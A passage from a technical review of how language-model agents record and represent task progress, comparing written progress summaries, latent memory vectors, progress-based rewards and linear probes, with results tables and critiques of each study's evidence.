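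For other subtasks, such as heating or placing an object, DeepSeek had to assume under the rules that the object was available, describe only the operation, and avoid explaining progress in terms of unmet conditions or missing objects. This keeps the summaries short, but the model gets few examples of reports that something is missing or a condition is unmet, which a supervisor would most want to read. An agent trained under such rules might write "Contract folder opened" without adding that the contract was missing.

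After imitating the expert runs, the model is then trained on a mixture of expert runs and its own. About a quarter of its own runs are failures. This second stage favours actions with a higher estimated value. Using Mistral-7B as the underlying model, Zhen and colleagues compare STEP-HRL with GLIDER, an earlier method that also has a planner and an actor but lets them read the accumulated history.

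| Method | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new variations | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDER | 67.31 | 65.14 | 70.02 | 74.83 |
| STEP-HRL | 80.28 | 75.21 | 96.43 | 97.01 |

The ALFWorld figures are success rates, while the ScienceWorld figures are average scores that include partial credit, which can be much higher than success rates. For example, a version of STEP-HRL built on Llama-3-8B averaged 43.4 on ten fruit-growing tasks, although no completed run is listed.

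STEP-HRL's advantage over GLIDER is large, but the methods differ in more than the progress summary. Zhen and colleagues also tested STEP-HRL without the summary, and scores on new ScienceWorld tasks fell with every underlying model. But in that version the actor receives only its subtask and the latest observation, so it has no memory of what it did earlier in the subtask. The result shows that the agent needs some memory, but written progress might still be no better than the full history. Testing this would require a version trained on the same data, with the full history in place of the summary.

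### Estimates revised in hindsight

PABU and STEP-HRL describe progress in words. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had agents report progress as a percentage with a short reason. Their first experiment involved no training and used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that matches a description.

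Asking agents to estimate their progress before each action lowered their success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one run, the agent reported 80% progress because it mistook an available colour option for one it had already selected.

Giving the agents examples from finished runs worked better, raising success to 59.6% and 47.3%. The same model had annotated these runs with progress percentages after seeing how they ended. But examples with random percentages and invented reasons gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so part of the improvement came simply from seeing example runs. The remaining advantage of about two points amounts to five of the 256 test tasks.

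Their training method, RePro, builds on this use of hindsight. The agent writes a live estimate with each action. When the run is over, it reads the whole run and the outcome and estimates its progress at every step again. The training reward for a step then includes

0.1 × (p_{t+1} − p_t)

where p_t is the hindsight estimate at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1. Added up over a run, these rewards come to 0.1 times the difference between the last estimate and the first, or 0.1 at most. Their main use is to show the algorithm which steps deserve credit. The agent gets a further reward when its live estimates are close to its hindsight estimates.

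Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained their models on percentages calculated by counting text. In RePro, the progress estimates come only from the model itself, and they determine the reward it receives. In one failed run, the model mistook a Henley T-shirt for the dress shirt it was supposed to buy and estimated its progress at 100%.

RePro nevertheless raised the success rate on WebShop, averaged over the later part of training, from 67.2% to 76.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 68.2% to 79.7% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 74.7% to 80.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The baseline agent also wrote live estimates and was trained with reinforcement learning, but without the hindsight estimates. Some of the improvement comes from a warm-up stage, in which the model imitates successful runs annotated by DeepSeek. Ma and colleagues therefore also trained agents with the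 warm-up but no hindsight rewards, and at their best these scored 4.7 to 6.6 points lower than RePro. Using the live estimates directly as rewards raised the success rate by about three points for the two smaller models but lowered it by four for the largest.

They also measured how well the estimates separate successful runs from failed ones, using the average gap, in percentage points, between the two groups' estimates at the same step.

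| Model size | Baseline, live estimates | RePro, hindsight estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.86 | 6.37 |
| 3 billion | 1.11 | 31.62 |
| 7 billion | −0.01 | 19.34 |

The baseline estimates were almost useless for predicting the outcome. The smallest model's estimates rose in almost a straight line with the number of steps, whether the run succeeded or failed, so counting steps would have given the same information. The largest model's estimates hardly changed during a run.

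The improvement in the right-hand column is much weaker evidence than it looks, because RePro's hindsight prompt tells the model whether the run succeeded and that the last estimate of a successful run should be near 100. The gap therefore partly measures whether the model uses this information, and even so it was only about six points for the smallest model. A supervisor watching a run as it happens would have only RePro's live estimates, which this comparison leaves out.

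### Whether agents act on written state

A written record of progress can improve an agent's decisions only if the agent acts on it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested this without any training. They kept the model and the task fixed and changed only how the agent received the state of the task.

Their agent manages a procurement project over a conversation of 44 turns. In the basic version the project has ten steps, and some depend on others. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one midway, and sometimes mentions a finished step again without asking the agent to redo it. An episode counts as a success only if the agent carries out every required step exactly as often as required, and does nothing else.

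In the weakest condition, the agent has the project brief and the conversation so far. In the second, a checklist shows the exact status of every step at each turn. In the third, software works out which step the user means and instructs the agent, for example by telling it that the step is already complete. In the strongest, the software also blocks any action that conflicts with its record.

| How the state reaches the agent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning at each turn | Qwen3.6-35B |
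|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Exact checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directives | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Each figure is the success rate over 128 episodes. Without reasoning at each turn, the larger model failed almost half the time even when given a perfect record. In one episode, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The agent noted that the checklist marked this step as done, then ordered the certificate again.

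The directives helped much more, but they include a judgement about what the user wants in addition to the state. The success rate of 0.98 is weak evidence about the agent, because a program with no memory that carried out every request would score 0.99 with the same block in place. Enforcement also depends on an accurate record. When Zhang and colleagues introduced an average of about 0.8 errors per episode into the software's record, success fell from 0.98 to 0.72. On a different benchmark, where the difficulty was recognising from free text when to act, showing the record worked better than enforcement.

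An agent that kept its own unchecked ledger scored 0.70, compared with 0.55 for one that read the perfect checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down a state affects behaviour more than reading it. The ledger agent still repeated finished steps more than 20 times in 128 episodes.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) offer an explanation in *Computation, Not Memory*. Their agents, built on models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, move files between folders and must leave locked files alone. The agents sometimes receive a message that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked, so they have to work that out from the history.

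Without written reasoning, 22.8% of the smaller model's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With reasoning before each action, the rate was about 2%, and it stayed that low when the researchers deleted the earlier reasoning from the prompt. An accurate table of the locks did not give the same benefit. When the researchers replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, its actions followed the replacement. This is direct evidence that an agent acts on what it has just written, at least in this small task.

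Old notes were less reliable. They helped an agent that wrote no new reasoning while they were still correct. The researchers then tested 75 cases in which an unlocked file had later been locked. Without new reasoning, an agent built on the smaller model moved the file in 31 cases when it had its old notes and in 10 when it didn't. With both the notes and new reasoning, it moved the file in 21.

These results favour designs that rewrite the progress summary after every observation, as PABU and STEP-HRL do. But the new summary has to reflect the latest event, because one copied from the previous step is as out of date as an old note.

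### The missing latent comparison

None of the training studies includes a matched latent version, so they can't show whether progress is better carried in text or in activations. Jiang and colleagues leave "learned latent-state models" to future work. STEP-HRL's value predictors take hidden states as input, but its agent still writes down its progress, so the predictors don't replace the text.

A matched test of written and latent progress would use the same model, runs and progress labels for both. One agent would learn to write its progress before it acts, such as "find the book (1 of 2)", while the other would write no progress but have its hidden state supervised with the same label. Both would learn from the same selection of actions, since PABU's ablation shows that this choice alone can make a 36-point difference. Writing also gives a model extra computation, so a third agent should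 write filler of the same length.

The test would need several training runs of each agent. Ma and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter baseline three times with reinforcement learning on WebShop, and its success rates had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Results from PABU's simpler training on ALFWorld may vary less. But variation of that size could easily hide the 5.5-point gain that came with PABU's belief state, and Jiang and colleagues give no margin of error for that gain.

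Each agent would also need testing in the format on which it trained. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, trained small models to process tables in 16 steps. Models that learned from a compact view, which showed only the tables needed for the next step, completed all 50 test tasks in that view. With every table visible they completed none, although nothing was missing, and the same thing happened in three separate training runs. Taking the progress text away from a PABU agent, or giving it back its full history, could cause a similar collapse simply because the input looked unfamiliar. (In ScienceWorld, with a much larger model, training on the compact view improved the choice of actions in both views, so the effect is not universal.)

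Jiang and colleagues and Zhen and colleagues report task success, number of steps and compute use, but they don't check the progress text against the environment state, so its accuracy is unknown. An agent trained on PABU's labels is likely to miss lost progress, because the labels come only from successful runs and each stage either continues or gives way to the next. If the office agent had been trained on such labels, it would have seen no examples of progress going backwards before it deleted the contract.

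Choi and colleagues come closer to making the missing comparison, because they reuse STEP-HRL's agent and training data and also supervise the hidden states.

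## Experiments that supervise hidden states

Researchers connect progress to hidden states in ways that are easy to confuse. One design adds a head, a small predictor that outputs progress from the agent's hidden states, and trains both the head and the agent on the head's error, which changes those hidden states. A second design uses that error to train only the head, though the head's output may still serve as a reward or a warning. A third goes further and replaces the agent's written notes with vectors that the agent carries from step to step.

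Progress heads are older than language-model agents. Around 2019, researchers working on agents that follow route instructions added a head that estimated how close the agent was to its goal. ALFRED is the benchmark of household instructions and demonstrations from which ALFWorld takes its tasks. Its 2020 baseline agent had heads that predicted the share of steps taken and the share of subgoals completed, and their errors also trained the network beneath them.

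### One written memory, four extra losses

KEEPER applies the same idea to a language model that records its progress in words. Choi and colleagues started with STEP-HRL's agent, which reads a short written memory instead of its history, and added as many as four losses on the hidden state behind that memory.

During training, the model receives the subtask, the old memory, the last action and the new observation, followed by the whole reference memory, which is the text it should learn to write. The hidden state h comes from the last layer at the end of that text. A learned layer maps h to q, a vector in the 384-dimensional space of a fixed text encoder φ, and two of the losses use q.

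The reward loss is the term ℓ(r(h), y) defined earlier, which trains a small predictor r to output a label y from h. The label is +1 for an action that finishes a subtask, −1 for an invalid action and 0 for any other, so the number of +1 labels in a run is the number of completed subtasks. For the first 500 training batches, the error from the memory's hidden state updates only the predictor. After that, it also updates the model.

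The next-context loss is

L_next = 1 − cos(F(h), φ(c))

where c is the text of the next observation and the next reference memory, F is another predictor, and cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Two histories can have the same reward label but lead to different situations, and this loss penalises a model whose hidden states don't distinguish them.

The alignment loss compares the hidden state with m, the reference memory itself:

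L_align = 1 − cos(q, φ(m))

The stability loss limits how much a change in the old memory affects the new hidden state. Choi and colleagues alter the old memory by deleting a sentence, swapping an object or location, or inserting an invented statement. With primes marking the altered versions,

ρ = ‖q − q′‖ / ‖φ(m_old) − φ(m_old′)‖

L_stable = max(0, ρ − 1)²

The actual denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If an edit moves the old memory's embedding by 0.4 and moves q by 0.6, then ρ is 1.5 and the penalty is 0.25. The penalty is meant to stop an error in one memory from growing in the next. But a model could lower it by making q almost constant, and would then ignore true statements along with false ones.

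The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B. The first figure in each cell is the score after imitation training, and the second is the score after offline reinforcement learning, which used none of the extra losses. As in STEP-HRL's results, the ScienceWorld figures are average scores and the ALFWorld figures are success rates.

| Extra loss | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
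|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.39 → 45.46 | 45.23 → 42.11 | 93.57 → 94.29 | 92.54 → 92.54 |
| Reward | 49.39 → 52.43 | 49.01 → 50.48 | 96.43 → 95.71 | 95.52 → 94.78 |
| Next context | 45.96 → 47.81 | 44.46 → 46.31 | 92.86 → 93.57 | 91.79 → 92.54 |
| Alignment | 41.85 → 46.82 | 40.90 → 44.62 | 92.14 → 92.86 | 90.30 → 91.04 |
| Stability | 49.12 → 49.52 | 48.63 → 49.02 | 95.71 → 95.00 | 94.78 → 94.03 |
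| All four | 48.32 → 50.28 | 47.73 → 49.65 | 92.86 → 93.57 | 91.79 → 93.28 |

The reward loss gave the best score in every column at both stages. The alignment loss did worst after imitation training, lowering the score on seen ScienceWorld tasks by 6.5 points. The gains from the reward and stability losses were not additive when Choi and colleagues used all four losses together.

Alignment may have failed because h already includes the reference memory. The model can satisfy the loss by extracting the meaning of a text it has just read, which doesn't teach it to write that text on its own. Text encoders can also place contradictory sentences close together, so "the pot is empty" and "the pot contains something" may be nearly identical targets. KEEPER's experiments don't test either explanation.

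The gains are small, and each condition had only one training run. On seen ALFWorld tasks, the rise from 93.57% to 96.43% is four more successes in 140 episodes, and two equally good agents would often differ by that much. The largest gap is on unseen ScienceWorld tasks after reinforcement learning, where the reward loss beats the baseline by 8.4 points. But the baseline fell by three points during that stage and ended below every other condition, including alignment, so an unlucky baseline run could explain much of the gap. Results from a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, give the ranking some support, though Choi and colleagues tested it only on ALFWorld. Reward again came first, with three more successes than the baseline on each set of tasks, and alignment again came last.

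Even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the written memory had improved. The planner, actor and memory writer share the weights that the extra losses change, so the agent may have scored higher just because it chose better actions. There was also no condition with shuffled reward labels, which would have shown whether the content of the labels mattered.

Choi and colleagues traced two claims through one run of the baseline agent to see how its memory goes wrong. The old memory placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as holding an unknown substance. The new observation showed the kitchen and an empty pot. The model corrected the location in its next memory but kept the claim about the pot, and repeated it through several more observations of an empty pot. Eventually the wording became vague and the claim disappeared, but the memory never stated that the pot was empty. Meanwhile,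 the corrected location became wrong again. The reward and stability losses are meant to reduce such errors, but no matching trace exists for an agent trained with them.

### When reward alone teaches the state

KEEPER's scores do not show whether the extra losses changed what the hidden states encode, or whether ordinary training on reward would have had the same effect. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) measures reward and hidden states together, but in much simpler tasks.

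Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as symbols arrive. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A small recurrent network picks about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. Its input includes every symbol but never the state, and it gets a reward only at the end, if the number of 1s is even. Since the automaton is known, Allchin can compute the best achievable success rate and use a linear probe to check whether the network's hidden state encodes the true state.

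With a deliberately weak reinforcement-learning algorithm, the network reached 0.66 of the best achievable success on parity, no better than random play at 0.67. The probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common state. Five times as much training changed neither result. On a task that requires tracking a remainder after division by 3, the same extra training raised success from 0.51 to 0.95 and increased the probe's lead over always guessing the most common state from 2 to 34 percentage points.

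Allchin then used a stronger algorithm and made the task harder by increasing the divisor, k. For comparison, other networks were also trained, through an auxiliary loss, to predict the true state at every step.

| Divisor k | Success with reward alone (1 = best possible) | Probe's lead, as a share of its lead with the auxiliary loss | Change in success from the auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
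| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 | +0.43 |

The auxiliary loss helped where networks trained on reward alone had failed to learn the state. This pattern arises partly because a network already scoring 0.97 has almost no room to improve.

Usually only a simulator can supply the true state as a label, so Allchin also tried a loss with a target that an agent could observe. In the task with divisor 5, an extra symbol revealed the state at one step in ten and was noise otherwise, and the loss trained the network to predict this symbol. Success reached 0.93. Networks that saw the symbol but were trained without the prediction loss reached 0.90, so most of the improvement came from the better observations. The loss made a larger difference on sequences at least twice as long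 as those in training, where it raised success from 0.61 to 0.80. KEEPER's next-context loss has a similar form but lowered Llama's scores after imitation training, so the benefit doesn't automatically extend to language models.

Poor performance had two different causes that were hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. On a task based on barcode checksums, the network failed and its hidden state encoded almost nothing about the true state. On another task, where the sequence had to end in 1000, a probe of the hidden state beat a constant guess by 62 points, but success was only 0.41 of the best possible. An auxiliary loss on the state is a more obvious remedy for the checksum network than for a network that already encodes the state but plans badly.

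The structure of a task partly predicts which will happen. In parity, no later symbol can erase the effect of an earlier one. Of 103 new automata with this property, 86 produced networks that failed to encode the state adequately, compared with 20 of 50 without it. Networks had no difficulty with a latch, a fact that stays true once it becomes true, and a deleted contract is roughly that kind of fact. Allchin also extracted simplified automata from seven real process logs, covering loan applications, building permits, fines and similar work. None had the property found in parity, and reward alone was enough for all seven.

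These networks have about 63,000 weights and are trained from scratch. In a preliminary test with Qwen language models, the state was already partly decodable before reinforcement learning began, at least on short sequences, which left less for the models to learn from reward.

### Credit from differences in progress

Allchin found that changing the reward could increase the probe's lead on parity as much as a loss on the hidden state. The lead reached 30 points when the network was rewarded at each step for the change in its true probability of success, compared with 28 points when a loss trained it to predict the state directly. Nobody knows the true probability for a real agent, so developers train a predictor of progress and reward the agent for changes in the predictor's output.

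Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, build such a predictor from a language model with a small head on its last hidden layer. It outputs a contribution c for each step, and its training loss for a run is

L = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n − R)²

where R is the final reward. Progress after step t is the running sum p_t = c₁ + … + c_t, so the credit for a step is p_t − p_{t−1}. RePro used the same difference with percentages that the agent wrote.

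Suppose that estimated progress in a successful four-step run goes from 0 to 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. The credits are then 0.3, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.6. They telescope, which means that the intermediate values cancel in the sum:

(0.3 − 0) + (0.6 − 0.3) + (0.4 − 0.6) + (1.0 − 0.4) = 1.0

An agent therefore can't collect extra reward by undoing work and redoing it, as long as the estimate falls by as much as it later rises.

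The loss constrains only the sum of the credits, so credits of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would fit this run just as well. The estimator learns a sensible division only by fitting many runs in which different steps went right or wrong. In the office agent's failed run, the credits should add up to 0. If the estimator assigns 0.5 to filing and totalling the invoices, it has to subtract 0.5 elsewhere. The penalty belongs at step 11, where the deletion happened, but placing it at step 20 would give the same loss for that run.

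The estimator and the agent both start from Llama-3.2-3B, but they are separate models, and the estimator's training error is not backpropagated into the agent. The agent receives only a scalar reward, αc_t + βg_t, where g_t is 1 if the environment could carry out the action and 0 if not. Reinforcement learning with this reward changes the agent's weights, and so its hidden states, but no loss requires those states to represent progress. SPA-RL therefore provides evidence about using progress as a reward, but little about whether the agent's hidden states represent progress.

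SPA-RL completed 79.1% of ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks, compared with 73.9% for the same reinforcement-learning algorithm without the step rewards. Removing the progress credit and keeping only the signal for executable actions lowered SPA-RL's success rate to 77.6%, a difference of two tasks.

*T2SPO* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for a fall in the estimated number of turns remaining. It takes states from past successful runs and labels each with the number of turns that were left. A text encoder turns the states into vectors, and TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from small tables of examples, estimates the turns left in a new run by comparing it with 256 labelled examples. Neither the encoder nor TabPFN changes during training. If the estimates for a run are 8, 6, 7, 3 and finally 0 turns, the raw credits are 2, −1, 4 and 3, which add up to the overall fall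 of 8. *T2SPO* then rescales and clips the credits, so they no longer add up exactly to that fall.

On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 75.8% when trained with T2SPO and 66.1% with GRPO, which gives every step in a run the same credit. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rates were 73.7% and 56.8%. On ALFWorld, the smaller model gained only 1.9 points, and its three training runs had a standard deviation of 10.0 points. The GRPO figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gains. That paper's method, which compares actions taken from the same state, did better than T2SPO on ALFWorld at both model sizes.

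Like PABU's labels, T2SPO's examples come only from successful runs, so the predictor would estimate a modest number of remaining turns for the office agent even after the last copy of the contract was gone. Zhang and colleagues tried taking up to a quarter of the examples from failed runs and labelling those states with the maximum run length. Success on ALFWorld rose from 83.6% to 89.3% for the larger model and barely changed for the smaller one, but success on WebShop fell for both. The label is crude because it assigns the same distance to a hopeless state and a temporary detour.

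Another method doesn't use a predictor. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) compares the probability of each action before and after reinforcement learning. If training raises an action's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the step scores log 3, or about 1.1. In theory this score measures how much better an action is than the usual alternatives, so it applies to single steps and doesn't measure how much of the task is done.

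All these credits are predictions, and a step that precedes a rise in predicted progress may not have caused it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes an agent whose choice between two actions always matches a hidden fact, and which always succeeds. Its logs would look the same whether the first action raised the average success rate by 50 percentage points relative to the second or lowered it by 50. To find out which is true, a researcher has to restore the exact situation and try the other action.

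### Heads on the agent's own hidden states

Unlike SPA-RL and T2SPO, which take hidden states from another model, POISE (*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, by Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026, a different team from KEEPER's) uses the agent's own. It fits a linear probe to the model's hidden states and measures of its uncertainty to predict the average reward the model can expect on a given problem. Reinforcement learning uses this prediction as a baseline, so success on a hard problem counts for more than success on an easy one.

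The probe uses hidden states from the model's answer, and training would be biased if an answer's baseline depended on that same answer. POISE therefore samples two answers to each problem and uses the probe's prediction from each as the baseline for the other. Suppose the probe predicts 0.4 from the first answer's hidden states and 0.5 from the second's. If the first answer is right (reward 1) and the second is wrong (reward 0), their training signals are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. This swap also means that training does not reward the model for producing hidden states that mislead the probe about its current answer.

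On several models and types of problem, POISE's probe was often more accurate than a separate value model as large as the one being trained. The probe also had more information, because it received hidden states from a finished answer and the separate model did not. But POISE predicts how hard a problem is for the model, and its prediction for a multi-step task would be the same at step 2 as at step 15. The prediction error trains only the probe, so POISE uses value information already present in the model.

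Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models*, train robot controllers to carry out short commands such as grasping or pulling. Their loss adds the average squared error in predicted progress to the usual penalty for departing from demonstrated actions. It updates both the head that predicts progress and the adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the controller. Unlike KEEPER, which discards its predictors after training, this method keeps the head in use. A monitor compares the head's output with a threshold to decide whether the robot should continue, move on or get a new plan from a planning model.

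The number covers only the current command, so a robot that is 95% of the way through grasping the wrong cup would output 0.95. On three real-robot tasks, success rose from 16.7% to 58.3%, but the full system also adds the planner and specialised controllers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the head's effect. *RoboStep* (2026) uses an explicit index of the current step instead of a continuous number. It advances the index only when a vision-language model has confirmed from camera images that the step is complete, which gives people something they can check.

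### Latent memory in place of text

All the designs so far let an agent that writes notes keep writing them. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the notes. Its agent sees the goal, the current observation, the available actions and its last action as text, and must fit everything else it remembers into 12 vectors placed before that text.

Four of these vectors come from a "Common" state, meant for what the agent has established. The other eight are "Deltas", meant for competing guesses about what it has not seen, and each has a weight. Suppose one guess is that a laptop is on the bed and another is that it is in a drawer. The agent opens the drawer and finds it empty. If that outcome had a probability of 0.9 under the bed guess and 0.1 under the drawer guess, the log-probabilities are −0.11 and −2.30. LAMB subtracts their average, so with only these two guesses the evidence is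 +1.10 for the bed guess and −1.10 for the drawer guess. A learned update then revises the vectors and their weights.

The training loss is

L = L_act + λ₁ · (L_state + L_out) + λ₂ · L_com

Four losses train the belief modules and adapters on an otherwise frozen 8-billion-parameter model. L_act penalises departures from expert actions. L_state trains the vectors to predict facts taken from the simulator, such as where objects are, and L_out trains them to predict the result of the next action. L_com trains the Common state to tell real observations from altered ones. The simulator's facts are unavailable when the agent runs.

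LAMB completed 92.5% of 200 ALFWorld tasks within 30 actions, compared with 86.5% for PABU, whose agent writes out its progress. On ScienceWorld the figures were 83.5% and 61.5%, but Jiang and colleagues had reported 85.5% for PABU, above LAMB's score, so the size of the ScienceWorld gain depends heavily on how each team ran the test. On ALFWorld, LAMB also generated fewer tokens per task than PABU (211 against 499) and took less time (19 seconds against 42).

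Two ablations on ALFWorld suggest that the gain does not come from latent memory alone. Without the loss on simulator facts, LAMB's success rate within 30 actions fell to 86.5%, the same as PABU's. When Ding and colleagues replaced the Common and Delta structure with 12 unstructured vectors, the success rate within 50 actions fell from 95.5% to 51.5%, well below the 82.0% reached by an agent with no memory vectors in its input.

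The latent memory retained details well. In a test on recorded runs, a linear probe had to identify an earlier observation from four candidates. It was right 98% of the time with the Common state, even eight steps later, and 25% of the time with PABU's summary, which is chance. But the test favours a memory that already consists of vectors, because it measures what a linear probe can use, and Ding and colleagues turned PABU's text into a vector by averaging its embeddings. Behaviour is better evidence of the difference. On ALFWorld, 20% of PABU's actions repeated an action that had already failed, and none of LAMB's did.

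LAMB's drawback is that nobody can read its memory. A supervisor can read a PABU agent's "find the book (1 of 2)" and compare it with the room, but can see only the actions of a LAMB agent. If the office agent used such a memory and began opening old emails to find a lost contract, its supervisor couldn't read the reason. The names of the Common and Delta vectors don't help much either, since Ding and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't force the vectors to divide information in any unique, meaningful way.

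Developers could keep the part of LAMB that predicts simulator facts and use it as a decoder. It would give probabilities for questions labelled during training, such as which drawer holds the laptop. An office disk may have no simulator to supply those labels, and a decoder trained without labels for deleted contracts would have no output for them.

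## Probes for how much work is done and how much remains

A developer can also fit a linear probe to a model's hidden states without changing its weights. The data are usually traces, the complete texts that the model writes while working on a set of problems. The developer labels each token with its relative position in the trace, so token 300 of 1,200 gets 0.25. The test traces have to come from different problems than the training traces, because neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states and a random split of tokens would put near-copies of the test data in the training set.

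These labels take no extra work to produce, since they can be read off a finished trace, but they measure only the share of computation spent. *Don't Stop Me Now* (2024) describes an early probe of this kind, meant to help a server schedule its requests. The probe is a classifier on a model's intermediate layers that predicts which of ten ranges between 0 and 512 contains the number of tokens still to come. It can help with scheduling even if no one knows why it succeeds, but determining whether a model keeps track of its task requires finding out what the probe is detecting.

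### The progress vector

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, studied two open models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. They sampled five answers to each of 30 competition-level maths problems from MATH-500 and 30 primary-school word problems from GSM8K. They then trained a linear probe to predict j/N from the last layer's hidden state at each reasoning token, where j is the token's position and N is the length of the reasoning. They call the probe's weights the "progress vector". A two-layer network did no better than the linear probe.

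Predictions for single tokens were noisy, so Eisenstadt and colleagues smoothed them over time. They also trained a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one token to the next, on MATH-500. It had a lower error than the linear probe on new MATH-500 problems and on GSM8K, which was not in its training data. But a recurrent network can count the tokens it has received, so its success is weaker evidence about what any single hidden state contains.

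Predicted progress sometimes fell. In one trace it dropped at token 665, where the model already had an answer but started solving the problem again by another method. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" tended to lower the prediction, and "right" and "so" tended to raise it.

### Overclocking the reasoning

To test whether the vector affects behaviour, Eisenstadt and colleagues added a multiple of it to the last layer's hidden state at each step:

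h′ = h + αθ

This raises the probe's output by α times the squared length of θ. They call the procedure overclocking when α is positive. Larger values of α shortened the reasoning, in one example by a factor of nearly six with the same correct answer.

They then counted correct answers under token limits. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter model on 420 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K. The "instruction" is to be concise.

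| Problems and token limit | Unmodified | Vector, α = 100 | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 512 | 36 | 100 | 53 | 148 |
| MATH-500, 1,024 | 154 | 201 | 211 | 256 |
| MATH-500, 2,048 | 278 | 284 | 316 | 300 |
| GSM8K, 256 | 12 | 36 | 16 | 45 |
| GSM8K, 512 | 221 | 245 | 224 | 247 |
| GSM8K, 1,024 | 285 | 285 | 285 | 284 |

The gains are large where the limit is tight, because the unmodified model usually ran out of tokens before it answered. They almost vanish at the highest limits. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the vector lowered the number of correct answers at the highest limits, from 112 to 102 on MATH-500 and from 40 to 38 on GSM8K. (Those totals are low partly because this model often failed to put its answer in the required format.)

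With the vector, the model answers sooner, and some of the additional answers are wrong. Eisenstadt and colleagues write that the error rate did not change, which is true of the larger model on MATH-500 at 512 tokens, where about one answer in 18 was wrong with or without the vector. At 2,048 tokens, however, wrong answers rose from 2 out of 280 to 12 out of 296, and adding the vector to the instruction raised them from 5 out of 321 to 37 out of 337.

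They take the shorter reasoning as evidence that the vector is an active control signal. A simpler possibility is that adding the vector made words like "wait" rarer, which would shorten the reasoning even if the model had no estimate of its progress. The last layer comes just before the model scores the possible next tokens, so adding a constant vector there makes some words more likely and others less likely at every step. A comparison with random vectors of the same size would have helped, but the study doesn't include one.

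Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, steered with a different vector, the difference between a model's average hidden states for hard and easy questions, measured before it starts to reason. Subtracting this vector shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy. Adding a moderate amount raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points in five models. The two studies are compatible if shorter reasoning helps a model that would otherwise run out of tokens but lowers accuracy when the model has enough tokens to finish.

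### Predicting the number of tokens left

In *How Much is Left?* (July 2026, revised November), Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues fitted linear probes to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict the number of tokens remaining instead of the share completed. They used seven datasets. In two synthetic datasets, the model counts up to a given number or down from it, so the prompt determines how long the answer should be. The other five contain maths problems at two levels, multiple-choice questions, long reasoning problems and trivia.

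One probe predicts the length of the whole answer from only the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The baseline always guesses the median length in the training data, which is the constant guess that minimises mean absolute error. The probe beat this baseline in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's average error was 5 tokens on a counting-down task, compared with 150 for the median, and 42 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 59. The hidden state therefore contains information about the answer's length before the model starts writing it. Sheng and colleagues found the same for reasoning models, with correlations above 0.8 between predicted and actual length.

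A second probe makes a new prediction at every token. Merzouk and colleagues compared it with a constant guess and with a countdown, which starts from the first probe's estimate and subtracts one per token. These are the average errors for Llama, in tokens:

| Dataset | Constant median | Countdown from the prompt estimate | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
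| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The countdown is the more informative comparison because, after the prompt, it uses only the number of tokens generated so far. Across the three models, the probe at every token beat the countdown in 14 of 20 cases. In the other six, the hidden states during the answer added nothing that the probe could use.

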